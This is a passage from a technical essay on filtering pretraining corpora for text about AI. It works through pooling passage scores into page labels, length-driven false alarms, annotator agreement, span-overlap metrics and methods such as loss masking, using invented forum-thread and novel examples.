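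| Thread of 40 chunks without AI | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.55 | 0% |
| News item | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 100% |
| Novel with the robot scene | 0.90 | 0.031 | 0.13 | 1.00 | 1.25% |
| Novel without it | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.99 | 0% |

The maximum separates pages with AI from pages without it, but not pages about AI from pages that mention it once. The mean puts the news item far above everything else, but it puts the novel with a robot only 0.011 above the novel without one. A thread with slightly unusual vocabulary, whose chunks all scored 0.035, would rank above the novel with the robot.

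The mean of the top *m* chunks falls between these two and depends heavily on *m*. The car thread scores 0.86 with the top two chunks, 0.44 with the top 10% and 0.23 with the top 20%. A fixed fraction selects more chunks from a longer page, so it dilutes a short AI passage, though less than the mean does. A fixed number of chunks avoids this dilution.

Noisy-or gives 0.55 to a thread of 40 chunks that each score 0.02, because 1 − 0.98⁴⁰ = 0.55, and it gives the two novels nearly the same score. The 0.55 would be correct if 2% of the chunks that score 0.02 were about AI, scattered at random, because 55% of such threads would then contain AI somewhere. But a classifier's lowest scores are seldom that accurate as probabilities, and 0.02 may be the lowest score it ever gives. A developer can treat scores below 0.1 as zero, which lowers both pages without AI to 0 and leaves the car thread at 0.98.

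Learned pooling replaces the fixed formula with one fitted to labelled pages. Attention pooling, for example, classifies a weighted sum of the passages' vectors, Σ *a*ₖ*h*ₖ. Simpler versions classify the average, Σ *h*ₖ / *K*, or the maximum of each vector component across passages. A small transformer can also process the sequence of vectors, updating each one using the others, before a classifier scores the result.

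A transformer could in principle learn that the defence of the chatbot answers the complaint, a relation that no formula based on separate passage scores can express. But if the network outputs only a page label, the developer can no longer inspect passage scores or compute the relevant share.

### Why long pages set off more false alarms

The any-passage rule flags a page whenever its maximum is above the threshold, so each extra chunk is another chance for an error. Suppose the classifier wrongly flags a fraction *f* of the chunks that aren't about AI, and its errors are independent. A page of *K* such chunks escapes with probability (1 − *f*)ᴷ, so the rule wrongly flags it with probability

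*F* = 1 − (1 − *f*)ᴷ.

The table uses *f* = 1%. It also gives the probabilities of false alarms on at least two and on at least three of the page's chunks, and the value of *f* that would keep the any-passage rule's false-alarm rate at 1% for the whole page.

| Chunks on the page | At least one false alarm | At least two | At least three | *f* needed for a page rate of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0% | 0% | 1% |
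| 40 | 33% | 6% | 0.8% | 0.025% |
| 200 | 87% | 60% | 32% | 0.005% |

A classifier that is wrong about one chunk in a hundred therefore flags a third of threads the length of the car thread, even if none of them mentions AI. If one in twenty of these threads did mention AI, and the classifier flagged all of those, only about 14% of the flagged threads would mention AI.

A developer who checks a random sample of pages may not notice this, because most pages are short. In a corpus without any AI text, where nine pages out of ten have one chunk and the tenth has 40, the rule would flag about 4% of the pages, but those pages would contain 27% of the text.

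Errors on the same page are rarely independent, though. A classifier that mistakes electrical transformers for neural networks will make that mistake throughout a thread about substations but not in a thread about bread. If errors affected all of a page's chunks or none, the rate for the car thread would be 1%, the same as for a single chunk. If no page contained more than one error, it would be 40%, which is the highest possible rate and not far above the 33% for independent errors.

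Clustering also helps in less extreme cases. Suppose the classifier mislabels half the chunks in 2% of threads and none in the rest. Its average error rate is still 1%, but the any-passage rule flags only about 2% of threads. If half of the errors cluster this way and the other half are scattered evenly, the rule flags about 19%.

Overlapping windows also produce correlated errors, because one misleading sentence can appear in two windows. The car thread has 78 windows when each overlaps half of the next. If each window had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the page's false-alarm rate would be 54%. But many of those errors would be the same mistake counted twice, so the true rate should be closer to the rate for 40 non-overlapping chunks.

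Clustered misses make the classifier more likely to miss all the AI text on a page. If it has an 80% chance of finding each of the two chatbot posts, and its misses are independent, it finds at least one of them 96% of the time. If it always finds both or neither, it finds at least one 80% of the time. A classifier that doesn't recognize Wren as a robot could miss all three chunks of a scene.

### Keyword pairs have the problem too

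The word list that Tice and colleagues used can flag a page when a word for an intelligent entity and a negative word appear anywhere on it. Suppose 1% of ordinary 500-token chunks contain an entity word, 20% contain a negative word, and the words occur independently. A one-chunk page then has a 0.2% chance of containing both, so requiring the negative word removes four out of five false alarms. A 40-chunk page has a 33% chance of containing an entity word and a 99.99% chance of containing a negative word. Its chance of containing both is still 33%, so requiring the negative word removes almost no false alarms.

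When both words are rare, the rate climbs even faster. If each appears in 1% of chunks, the probability of finding both is 0.01% in one chunk and 11% across 40, which is more than a thousand times higher. A single word with the same frequency becomes only 33 times as likely. Page length matters more for pairs because the number of possible combinations grows with the square of the number of chunks.

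One remedy is a proximity limit, which requires the two words to appear in the same chunk or within a set number of tokens of each other. With the first set of frequencies, a same-chunk rule would flag 7.7% of 40-chunk pages instead of 33%. The robot car wash would no longer combine with dangerous brakes elsewhere in the thread. The rate still rises with page length, because a longer page has more chunks in which both words could appear. A limit also misses stories that introduce "the robot" once and describe its crime a page later using only "it".

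### Adjusting for length

A developer who prefers to score passages can make the threshold depend on page length. To hold a page's false-alarm rate at *F*, the threshold has to keep the rate per chunk at

*f* = 1 − (1 − *F*)^(1/*K*),

which is very close to *F* / *K* when *F* is small. For the car thread and a target of 1%, that is about 0.025%, or one false alarm in 4,000 chunks. Measuring such a low rate takes tens of thousands of chunks that are known not to be about AI. The stricter threshold also costs recall, since it may well be above the defence's 0.80. And the formula assumes independent errors, so it is usually stricter than it needs to be.

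A simpler method is to sort pages without AI text into length bands, score them with the chosen rule, and set each band's threshold from the results. This accounts for correlated errors without modelling them, although bands for very long pages may contain few examples.

Search engines have long corrected for length. Li and colleagues, in their survey of long-document search, give the formula for BM25, a standard method that ranks documents by the words they share with a query. For each word, it calculates

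IDF × TF × (*k*₁ + 1) / (TF + *k*₁ × (1 − *b* + *b* × length / average length),

with a closing bracket around the whole denominator. TF is the number of times the word occurs in the document, IDF is higher for words that are rare in the collection, and *k*₁ and *b* are settings. With the common values of 1.2 and 0.75, and an average page of 1,235 tokens, one mention of "chatbot" in a 20,000-token thread counts for about a seventh as much as one in an average page. This makes sense for a search engine that ranks pages by how well they cover a topic. A filter that has to find every page with AI in it would lose genuine brief mentions along with the false alarms.

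Another remedy is to require a minimum number of flagged chunks. If a page needs two, the false-alarm rate for 40 chunks falls from 33% to 6%, and with three it falls below 1%. But the news item has only one chunk and could never qualify, so short pages need an exception. The car thread has exactly two relevant chunks, so the classifier would have to find both. At 80% recall per chunk with independent errors, it would do so only 64% of the time. A fixed minimum is also too low for very long pages, since requiring three flagged chunks would still wrongly flag 32% of pages with 200 chunks.

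The minimum number of hits can instead grow in proportion to the page's length, which amounts to a threshold on the relevant share. Suppose a developer flags pages with a share of at least 3%. A page of 40 chunks then needs two hits and a novel of 240 needs eight. If each chunk has an independent 1% chance of a false hit, the false-alarm rate is 6% for the page and about 0.3% for the novel. Long pages now have the lowest false-alarm rates, but the rule also misses the novel with the robot scene, whose true share is 1.25%.

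### What three filters do

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) used the any-passage rule to remove documents about dual-use biology, which has legitimate uses but could also help someone make a weapon. Its filter has two stages. The first checks each document against a list of 6,178 technical terms. Over 90% of documents contain fewer than two of these terms and stay in the corpus without further checks. The rest go to a classifier based on ModernBERT, an encoder that accepts up to 8,192 tokens. The classifier scores longer documents in chunks, and the filter removes a document if any chunk scores above 0.0105.

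A threshold means little without its classifier. That one looks very low, and in the invented example it would flag every chunk of the car thread, whether or not a chatbot was involved. The team chose a value that removed about 5% of the midtraining data, because it preferred removing too much to missing dangerous text.

The length effect is probably mild for most of these documents because the chunks can be long. The pretraining corpus has 500 billion tokens in 410 million documents, an average of about 1,220 tokens each, so a typical document fits in one chunk. If each chunk filled the encoder's window, the car thread would need three chunks and the novel 15, though a short passage has less effect on the score of a chunk that long.

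The word list is more sensitive to document length. Its minimum-hits rule requires two terms anywhere in the document, so a textbook is more likely to meet it than an abstract. On a test set of scientific and other labelled texts, the list had a recall of 98% and a precision of 58%. Precision fell to 44% when O'Brien and colleagues added web pages that a language model had labelled. In the midtraining data, the classifier approved nearly half of the documents that the list had caught. However, the pretraining data for the filtered models was screened with the list alone.

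O'Brien and colleagues also pruned the list in a way that could help with AI text. They compared how often each candidate term occurred in papers on the target subject and in general biology papers, and kept a term only if at least 40% of its occurrences were in the target papers. A negative word such as "goals" would probably fail a similar test for AI, so it would not be paired with a mention of a robot mascot.

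CORTEX, the system for selecting Chinese web pages, combines window scores differently for different labels. Its encoder gives each window a logit, which is the logarithm of *p* / (1 − *p*) and can be any real number. To decide whether a page is time-sensitive, Gan and colleagues average the logits of all the windows. To score its quality, they average only the highest 20%, rounded up to a whole number of windows, so that the score depends on the most informative parts. They then convert each average back to a score between 0 and 1.

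Since CORTEX reads at most 14 windows, no more than three of them determine the quality score. On a page with five windows or fewer, only the highest-scoring window counts. A page can therefore pass because of one good stretch of text, so it makes sense for CORTEX to remove weak sentences afterwards.

Averaging logits gives different results from averaging scores. A score of 0.02 has a logit of −3.89, while 0.92 has a logit of only 2.44, so a confident "no" outweighs a fairly confident "yes". For all 40 chunks of the car thread, the top-20% rule would give 0.08 with logits and 0.23 with scores, and the full average would give 0.027 with logits and 0.062 with scores. These figures only illustrate the formula, because CORTEX trains its encoder on page labels and its window scores would differ from those of a separate passage classifier.

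Gan and colleagues choose the quality threshold after pooling. They set aside pages in their natural proportions and use 40% of them to find the threshold with the best F-score, weighting recall twice as heavily as precision. They then test that threshold on the other 60%. This corrects for the effect of pooling on the average page but not for page length, since every page gets the same threshold whether it has one window or fourteen.

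In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) combine a document's chunks before classifying it. They remove medical documents from FineWeb-Edu and then use some of them to suppress medical knowledge while a model trains. To classify a document, they turn each chunk into a vector with an existing encoder, scale the vectors to the same length and average them. A linear classifier, trained on document labels from a language model, then scores the average. Every part of the document contributes to its score, which is an advantage over reading only the opening.

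With a linear classifier, this is the same as averaging the chunks' logits, because *w* · (Σ *h*ₖ / *K*) + *b* = Σ (*w* · *h*ₖ + *b*) / *K*, where *w* and *b* are the classifier's fitted weights and bias. It therefore dilutes a short passage just as much, and the car thread would again score about 0.027 if its chunks had the logits above. A plain average also gives a short final chunk the same weight as a full one. If the car thread were split into 512-token chunks, for example, the last would have only 32 tokens.

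Dilution does little harm here because the language model was told to label each document by its subject, not its vocabulary. The classifier's F-score was 0.78, and it ranked a random medical document above a random non-medical one 98% of the time. Glarou and Jaggi raise the threshold to 0.75 for the documents they use to suppress knowledge, which gives a precision of 94% and a recall of 51%. They accept the low recall because each wrongly chosen document would make the model worse at something it should know. O'Brien and colleagues only remove documents, so false alarms do less harm in their case.

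### Older comparisons of the rules

None of these three filters comes with a test comparing several pooling rules on the same pages. The best comparisons are older and use encoders few developers would choose today, so the differences in score between rules are more informative than the absolute scores.

The clinical case is the closest to finding AI text in part of a page. In *Classifying Long Clinical Documents with Pre-trained Transformers*, Su, Miller and colleagues (2021) labelled hospital discharge summaries for obesity and 15 related diseases, any of which may take up only a small part of the text. The summaries averaged 1,836 tokens and were split into chunks of 202 tokens. A small transformer that combined the chunk vectors had an F-score of 0.743, while a network that scanned neighbouring chunks and took the maximum scored 0.682. Averaging the vectors scored 0.562, below the 0.600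 from a model that read only the first 512 tokens.

On a second task, identifying severe chest injuries from emergency notes, the rules ranked in the same order. But a simple classifier based on word counts beat them all, scoring 0.910 against 0.886 for the transformer, where 0.5 is chance. Su and colleagues suggest that the task may depend on a small set of key words. Finding any mention of AI could well be similar, which is a reason to test a word-count classifier before building anything more complicated.

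Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues (2019) found less reason to favour the maximum when labels describe a whole document. In *Extreme Multi-Label Legal Text Classification*, they labelled 57,000 EU laws with subjects from a list of more than 4,000. Their MAX-HSS method scores each section separately and takes the highest score for each subject. They had hoped it would preserve details that a network called HAN loses when it merges the sections' vectors, but its F-score was 0.671, against 0.680 for HAN and 0.698 for the best method, which ignored the division into sections.

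The gap was much larger for subjects with 50 or fewer training examples. On these subjects, MAX-HSS scored 0.463 and HAN 0.597 on a measure of how many of the top five predictions were correct. Chalkidis and colleagues conclude that combining predictions from separate sections isn't promising for this task. That conclusion may not extend to AI mentions. One section of a law can mention fruit imports without making them a subject of the whole law, but a single mention of AI is enough if the label means that AI appears anywhere on the page.

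Results from search suggest that the best rule depends on how many relevant passages a document usually has. BERT-MaxP, a 2019 system, scored each document by its best passage. In *PARADE*, Li, Yates and colleagues (2020) compared an updated version with Birch, which combines several of the highest passage scores, and with methods that pool vectors. They cut documents into overlapping passages of 225 tokens and used at most 16 per document. The scores below are higher when relevant documents are nearer the top of the first 20 results, and 1 is perfect.

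| Method | News articles | Government web pages | Genomics papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest passage score | 0.496 | 0.527 | 0.420 |
| Several of the highest scores | 0.545 | 0.552 | 0.460 |
| Average of vectors | 0.512 | 0.574 | 0.438 |
| Maximum of each vector component | 0.544 | 0.564 | 0.490 |
| Attention over vectors | 0.527 | 0.586 | 0.447 |
| Transformer over vectors | 0.566 | 0.609 | 0.465 |

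The transformer did best on news articles and government pages, but taking the maximum of each component did best on genomics papers. Taking the maximum also beat the transformer on a set of web searches, by 0.679 to 0.650 in 2019 and by 0.613 to 0.601 in 2020. Li and colleagues found that only 38% of the relevant government pages had just one relevant passage, compared with 62% of the genomics papers and about two-thirds of the documents in the web searches. A complicated rule can add less when one passage contains all the evidence, as on many pages that mention AI in passing.

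The plain maximum over scores came last in all three columns, which is evidence against using the any-passage rule to rank pages. But a search engine has to rank relevant documents against each other, so it can use evidence from several passages. A filter that only detects whether a page contains AI text doesn't need such a ranking. The methods in the table also differ in more than the rule, since a vector contains far more information than a score.

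Learned pooling may also need long pages in its training data. On the government pages, the transformer scored 0.568 when the team trained it with 8 passages per document and tested it with 64, and 0.582 with 64 for both. Newer comparisons are scarce, but in Harvey and colleagues' tests, attention pooling was also slightly better than the maximum at labelling whole head scans.

### When passages portray AI in opposite ways

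Additional AI passages can only strengthen the case that a page mentions AI, but they can cancel each other out when the label records how the AI behaves. Suppose a classifier scores portrayals from −1 (hostile, the AI behaves badly) to +1 (favourable, the AI behaves well), and gives the complaint −0.9 and the defence +0.7. The average of the two is −0.1, and the average over all 40 chunks is −0.005. Either average makes the thread look neutral, like one that only mentions a chatbot's opening hours.

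That label is false, because neither post is neutral. The thread trains a model on an accusation of deceit and then a defence, and we have no reason to think the model learns the average of the two. Mean-pooling the vectors before a linear classifier has the same effect, since it also averages the logits. Taking the score furthest from zero isn't much better. It labels the thread hostile and leaves out the defence, and it would have labelled the thread favourable if the classifier had been slightly more confident about the defence.

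Separate classifiers for hostile and favourable text avoid the cancellation, and taking the maximum score from each gives the car thread the label "mixed". But the length effect now applies to both classifiers. If each has an independent error rate of 1% per chunk, 11% of 40-chunk threads without any AI text would also be labelled "mixed". A thread with one hostile sentence and 10,000 favourable tokens would get the same label as a thread with equal amounts of each.

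It is better to record a separate relevant share for each kind of text. The last row of the table adds an invented thread of the same length with two plain posts about opening hours.

| Page | Hostile | Favourable | Neutral | No AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car thread | 2.5% | 2.5% | 0% | 95% |
| News item | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Novel | 0% | 1.25% | 0% | 98.75% |
| Thread about opening hours | 0% | 0% | 5% | 95% |

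An average would give the two threads nearly the same score, but the shares distinguish them. A developer can derive a single label from this record, such as "any hostile text" or "mostly favourable", and can change the definition later without running the classifier again. A developer who keeps only the label can't recover the shares. The record needs little storage, since four two-byte numbers for each of the 410 million documents in O'Brien and colleagues' pretraining corpus would take up about 3.3 gigabytes.

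The shares still don't show that the defence answers the complaint, or whether both posts describe the same chatbot. A chunk that contains both an accusation and a rebuttal needs either a separate label or better boundaries. Wrong passage labels also distort the shares, especially on long pages with little AI text. With an error rate of 1% per chunk, a classifier would wrongly flag two or three chunks of the novel, nearly as many as the three that contain the robot. It therefore makes sense to also store the position and scores of every flagged passage, so that someone can read the five or six flagged chunks and see which are about Wren.

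## Checking and counting labels by page, passage and token

The question of how much of a corpus is about AI has several correct answers, and the largest can be more than twenty times the smallest. Suppose a corpus has 100 pages. Ninety have 1,000 tokens each, and three of those are entirely about AI. The other ten are threads like the car thread, each 20,000 tokens long with one 1,000-token passage about AI. The corpus has 90 × 1,000 + 10 × 20,000 = 290,000 tokens.

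| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| How many pages have AI as their main subject? | 3 / 100 | 3% |
| What is the average page's relevant share? | (3 × 100% + 10 × 5%) / 100 | 3.5% |
| How many tokens are about AI? | 13,000 / 290,000 | 4.5% |
| How many 2,000-token chunks contain AI? | 13 / 190 | 6.8% |
| How many pages mention AI? | 13 / 100 | 13% |
| How many tokens are on pages that mention AI? | 203,000 / 290,000 | 70% |

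The chunk count depends on how the text is cut. With 500-token chunks, it would be 26 out of 580, or 4.5%, if the cuts fell at the edges of the AI passages.

A developer who wants to know how much AI text a model will read needs the 4.5% figure. Dropping every page that mentions AI would remove 70% of the corpus, and only 6.4% of the removed text would be about AI. Dropping just the three pages with AI as their main subject would remove 1% of the corpus but leave 10,000 of the 13,000 AI tokens.

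Counts of medical text in FineWeb-Edu vary in the same way. Rathi and Radford found that 18% of documents are medical by main subject, while about 77% contain at least one medical token. Glarou and Jaggi built a similar token classifier, which marks 9.2% of the corpus's tokens as medical at the threshold with the best F-score. Their document filter removes 20% of the tokens when set to catch 99% of medical documents, and on their test data only 45% of the documents it removes are medical. The two teams used different classifiers and thresholds, so the counting unit explains only part of the spread.

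Like the 70%, the 9.30% of pretraining data that Tice and colleagues flagged includes all the text on every flagged page.

### Testing a labeller on long pages

A random test set contains very few long pages. Glarou and Jaggi used a language model to label 50,000 random documents. To check the model, they labelled 300 other documents by hand, and its F-score was 0.89. If the 300 were typical of FineWeb-Edu, only two or three had more than 8,192 tokens, so the score is almost no evidence of how well the model labels threads and books.

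A hypothetical example shows what such a test set can miss. Suppose a passage classifier finds every chunk about AI and wrongly flags 1% of the others, with independent errors. One labeller runs it only on a page's first 500-token chunk, and another runs it on every chunk and applies the any-passage rule. The developer tests both on 100 pages with text about AI and 100 without, first using one-chunk pages and then 40-chunk pages. In the longer pages, the text about AI fills two neighbouring chunks at a random position.

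| Labeller | Short pages with AI flagged | Short pages without AI flagged | Long pages with AI flagged | Long pages without AI flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First chunk only | 100 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
| Any-passage rule | 100 | 1 | 100 | 33 |

On short pages, the two labellers give identical, nearly perfect results. On long pages, one misses almost all the AI content and the other flags a third of the pages with no AI content, for the reasons given in the section on page labels.

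Page labels alone can hide errors even on long pages. About one of the four pages in the third column was flagged because of a false alarm and happens to contain AI text. Such luck matters much more under the any-passage rule. A classifier that missed both AI chunks on every long page would still flag about 32% of those pages because of mistakes in the other 38 chunks, and a test that compared only page labels would count each one as correct. Annotators therefore need to mark where the AI text is.

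A better test sorts the corpus into length bands, such as under 1,000 tokens, 1,000 to 4,000, 4,000 to 16,000 and over 16,000. The developer draws the same number of pages from each band and reports precision and recall for each. If a band's sample includes 100 pages without AI content, a false-alarm rate of 33% has a margin of error of about nine percentage points, which is small enough to distinguish it from 1%.

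To get a figure for the whole corpus, the developer must correct for the oversampling of long pages. If a corpus has 900,000 short pages and 100,000 long ones, and the test uses 200 of each, every short test page represents 4,500 pages and every long one represents 500. The share of pages with AI content needs the same correction because it affects precision. In the invented test, half of the long pages contain AI content, so the any-passage rule has a precision of 100 out of 133, or 75%, compared with about 14% in the earlier example, where one long thread in twenty mentioned AI.

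Choosing test pages by keyword can also make recall look better than it is, because keywords can miss subtle cases. In *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?*, Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues (2024) studied passages of fan fiction that might need a content warning, for example about death or racism. Such passages are sparse in stories that can be as long as books, so the team used keyword lists to find candidates, and they acknowledge that this can miss subtler ones. A test set for AI text built this way would probably leave out characters like Wren. Some test pages should be drawn at random within each band, including pages that no keyword matched.

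Precision and recall also depend on the unit counted. Suppose a labeller correctly flags nine 1,000-token pages about AI and wrongly flags one 20,000-token thread. Its precision is 90% by page but only 31% (9,000 / 29,000) when pages are weighted by length. Weighting by length requires only page labels, but it treats every token on a correctly flagged page as correct. With marked spans, the developer can count only the tokens about AI. The table shows these counts for three labellers that make no mistakes on the 100-page corpus.

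| What the labeller flags | Page precision | Page recall | Token precision | Token recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pages with AI as their main subject | 100% | 23% | 100% | 23% |
| Pages that mention AI | 100% | 100% | 6.4% | 100% |
| AI passages only | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The page figures measure only how well a labeller judges whether AI text appears at all, so they can't distinguish the last two labellers. Plain accuracy would be even worse, because a labeller that marks nothing is right on 95% of the tokens in the car thread and 98.75% in the novel.

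### Measuring how far two spans overlap

Two people, or a person and a classifier, will seldom mark exactly the same words. A common measure of overlap is the Jaccard index, also called intersection over union. If *A* and *B* are the sets of tokens that each of them marked,

*J* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|,

which is the number of tokens that both marked divided by the number that at least one marked. It is 1 for identical spans and 0 for spans that don't touch.

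In the car thread, a person marks the complaint and the defence, which run from token 12,001 to token 13,000. A classifier that reads the thread in consecutive 512-token windows flags two of them, covering tokens 11,777 to 12,800. Both marked tokens 12,001 to 12,800, so the intersection has 800 tokens. The union has 1,000 + 1,024 − 800 = 1,224 tokens, and *J* is 800 / 1,224, or 0.65. Token precision is 800 / 1,024, or 78%, and token recall is 800 / 1,000, or 80%. The F-score, which equals 2*J* / (1 + *J*), is 0.79.

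Whether this counts as finding the passage depends on how much overlap is required. *SwissGov-RSD* (2025), a dataset in which annotators marked differences in meaning between related documents in two languages, matches spans at overlaps of 50%, 75% and 90%. The classifier's span would pass only at 50%. If the developer required identical boundaries, the span would count as one miss and one false alarm.

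For portrayal labels, the developer should compute the overlap separately for each label. If the classifier labels both windows "AI behaves badly", *J* is 500 / 1,024, or 0.49, for the complaint and zero for the defence. The combined figure of 0.65 does not show that the classifier mislabelled the defence.

On a page without AI content, the Jaccard index is undefined if the classifier marks nothing and zero if it marks any tokens, whether ten or ten thousand. The number of wrongly marked tokens is more useful for these pages.

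### How well people agree

A classifier's score depends on the labels people gave the test pages, so it matters whether two people would give the same labels. Good evidence would come from studies in which annotators label long texts as a whole and also mark spans in them, with agreement reported for each task. Such studies are hard to find. The closest ones cover fiction, law, news and medicine, not AI, and report agreement only for passages or spans.

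In fan fiction, one author chooses the warnings for a whole story, so agreement between labellers can't be measured at that level. Wiegmann and colleagues had three annotators judge each of 4,135 five-sentence passages. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.35 overall and ranged from 0.22 for war to 0.52 for racism. The share of passages counted as needing a warning was 46% (1,901 passages) if one vote was enough, 23% if two were required, and 9% (353 passages) if all three were.

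Applying the label "AI behaves badly" takes a similar judgement. Some readers will see a chatbot that repeats a dealer's false claim as deceptive, and others will see it as misinformed. A developer should expect even careful annotators to disagree, so it makes sense to keep the individual votes instead of only the majority's answer.

Stricter definitions seem to help annotators agree. For *Japanese Tort-case Dataset for Rationale-supported Legal Judgment Prediction* (2023), annotators had 16 pages of guidelines and five worked examples. They first decided whether a court judgment concerned torts (civil wrongs such as negligence) and then marked the parties' claims and the court's decisions in it. On 25 judgments that they annotated independently, their agreement was 0.654, measured with a version of alpha designed for spans.

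Much of the disagreement between annotators is about where a span starts and ends. *A Study on Agreement in PICO Span Annotations* (2019) examined spans that describe the participants, treatments and outcomes in reports of medical trials. Agreement on exact spans was very low among both crowd-workers and medical experts. The study therefore also measured agreement on spans that share one boundary or overlap at all.

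In two datasets, annotators agreed more on how to describe a passage than on which passages to mark. In *SwissGov-RSD*, the labels that two annotators of the English–French texts gave to matching spans had a correlation of up to 98 out of 100, but the correlation across all labels was 44. In *ClaimPT* (2026), a dataset of claims in Portuguese news articles, the Jaccard index for claims was 37% in a comparison restricted to material that both annotators had marked. When the annotators agreed that something was a claim, they mostly agreed on details such as who made it, with F-scores of 0.76 to 0.93. However, who made a claim is a more factual matter than whether an AI behaved well.

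Agreement on pages can be much higher than agreement on spans. If one person marks only the complaint in the car thread and another marks only the defence, both will say that AI appears on the page, but their spans don't overlap. The reverse can happen when the page label records whether AI is the main subject. Two people can mark the same passages in a news digest but disagree on the page label.

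### What marking spans costs

The annotators of fan fiction took an average of 33 seconds to judge a passage of about 88 words. At three words for every four tokens, the car thread has 15,000 words, or about 170 such passages. One person would need 94 minutes to judge them at the same rate. A length band of 100 such threads would take one person 156 hours, and three annotators would need three times that in total. The novel would take each person more than nine hours.

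Most of that time is probably spent reading. At 240 words a minute, 88 words take 22 seconds. An annotator has to read a whole thread to say truthfully that it never mentions AI, so labelling a long page takes nearly as long as marking spans in it. Page labelling seems much faster only because people can skim.

Marking the words adds little time when the spans are short. *SciREX* (2020), a dataset of full scientific papers, reports a time of 2.48 seconds for each mention of something like a method or a dataset. Annotators who corrected a program's marks worked 1.85 times as fast. They also had to add mentions that the program had missed, which made up 15% of the labels. The same shortcut could work for AI passages, but an annotator who checks only what a classifier has marked will never find the passages it missed, so someone still has to read a random sample of the unmarked text.

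### How much of a selected page is relevant

If a developer selects whole pages rather than spans, even pages that are almost certainly on the subject can still contain a lot of other text. Glarou and Jaggi selected documents with 94% precision in order to suppress medical knowledge, but only 71% of the tokens in a sample resembling those documents carried a medical label.

The 6% of documents that were selected by mistake can't explain the gap. If they contained no medical tokens and were as long as the rest, the truly medical documents would still average only about 76% medical tokens. But a sparse autoencoder labelled the tokens, not people, and some of the unmarked tokens may be ordinary words in medical sentences. A person marking whole passages might well get a higher figure.

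A looser selection of documents lowers the share. It was only about half in the documents that Rathi and Radford flagged, even though their rule for labelling a token was more lenient. Glarou and Jaggi likewise expect that using more of the documents they filtered out would increase the mix of medical and other text.

Tice and colleagues give no comparable figure for AI text. They print three of the midtraining documents that their filter flagged. Two are about AI throughout and the third is the podcast excerpt, so the examples can't support an estimate. The medical figure doesn't apply to AI text either. The word list is broad, which suggests a share well below 71%, but finding out how far below would require counting.

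A developer could estimate the share of flagged tokens that concern AI without having anyone mark whole pages. They could pick 400 random positions in the flagged text, so that longer pages are picked more often, and ask someone whether the passage around each position is about AI. The proportion of yes answers would estimate this share to within about five percentage points. At 33 seconds a passage, this would take one person less than four hours.

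## Removing a page, a passage or single tokens

Removing the two chatbot posts from the car thread makes sense only if a model can learn something from 1,000 tokens on a page about other things. An early sign that models can do this came from GPT-2, a 2019 language model. Its training documents were in English, but a few contained snippets of French. In one, the writer says he isn't the cleverest man in the world, then adds in French that he is no imbecile. Rathi and Radford recount that GPT-2's developers could get the trained model to produce basic French with a suitable prompt.

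Tokens in the same document can also differ in how much they affect a model. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues used influence functions, which estimate how a model's output would change if one piece of training data had been given slightly more or less weight in training. Their estimates for single tokens varied substantially within a document.

The kind of fragment also seems to matter. In *The Role of Mixed-Language Documents for Multilingual Large Language Model Pretraining* (2026), removing all bilingual documents from the training text lowered the average translation score from 22.3 to 9.8. Restoring only the documents that give the same content in both languages raised the score to 20.2, although they made up just 10% to 17% of the bilingual material. Text that only switches between languages made up 72%, but restoring it raised the score only to 12.4. By analogy, one post that describes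 what a chatbot did may teach a model more about AI than dozens that mention a chatbot in passing, but this is a guess based on translation results.

### Four ways to take out the chatbot posts

A developer can drop the whole thread, cut out the two posts, keep the posts but not train the model to predict them (loss masking), or replace each of their tokens with a placeholder. Dropping the thread loses 19 unrelated tokens for every token about AI, and dropping the family novel loses 79. The other three methods keep the unrelated text but differ in what the model reads around it.

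| Action | What the model reads | Tokens it learns to predict | Effect on the rest of the thread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the page | Nothing | 0 | All 19,000 unrelated tokens are lost |
| Cut the posts | 19,000 tokens, joined together | 19,000 | The posts on either side of the gap now touch, and later references to the chatbot make no sense |
| Mask the loss | All 20,000 tokens | 19,000 | The text is unchanged, and later posts still follow the chatbot posts |
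| Use placeholders | 19,000 tokens and 1,000 placeholders | 19,000 | Every post keeps its position, but later references to the chatbot make no sense |

Cutting text is simple and shortens the document, so training takes slightly less compute. But it also joins text that was originally separate. In a forum thread, a post about tyres followed by one about insurance looks normal. In the novel, however, a child would be trapped in a flooded house in one sentence and drying by a fire in the next.

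Masking and placeholders both change the training loss, the number that training tries to reduce. For a document of tokens *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the loss is

−Σ *m*ᵢ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *c*₁ … *c*ᵢ₋₁),

where *p* is the probability the model gives to the correct token and *c* is the text it reads as context. In ordinary training, every *m*ᵢ is 1 and the context is the document itself. Loss masking sets *m*ᵢ to 0 for the tokens about AI, so the model gets no reward for predicting them. Placeholders do the same and also replace those tokens in *c*, so the model can't read them.

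Masking is easy to add to existing training code. A common method is to give masked tokens a default label, often −100, that excludes them from the loss calculation. *Explainable Token-Level Noise Filtering for LLM Fine-Tuning Datasets* (Yang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to leave out unhelpful tokens. The model still has to process masked tokens, so masking saves no computation.

Under masking, the complaint and the defence can still affect how the model learns to predict later posts, but only within the same training sequence. If the thread is split into sequences of 2,048 tokens, the length Rathi and Radford used, only 1,336 tokens of ordinary text follow the chatbot posts in the same sequence. Later quotations are a bigger problem, because if four replies quote the complaint and the classifier misses the quotations, the model still learns to predict parts of the complaint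 four times.

### What dropping whole pages costs

C4 excludes any page that contains even one word from a list, which is the best-known case of dropping a whole page for a fragment. If one angry buyer in the car thread used a listed word about a dealer, this rule would discard the other 19,999 tokens. Rathi and Radford cite a 2021 study of C4 by Dodge and colleagues for the finding that unwanted words often occur in otherwise harmless documents.

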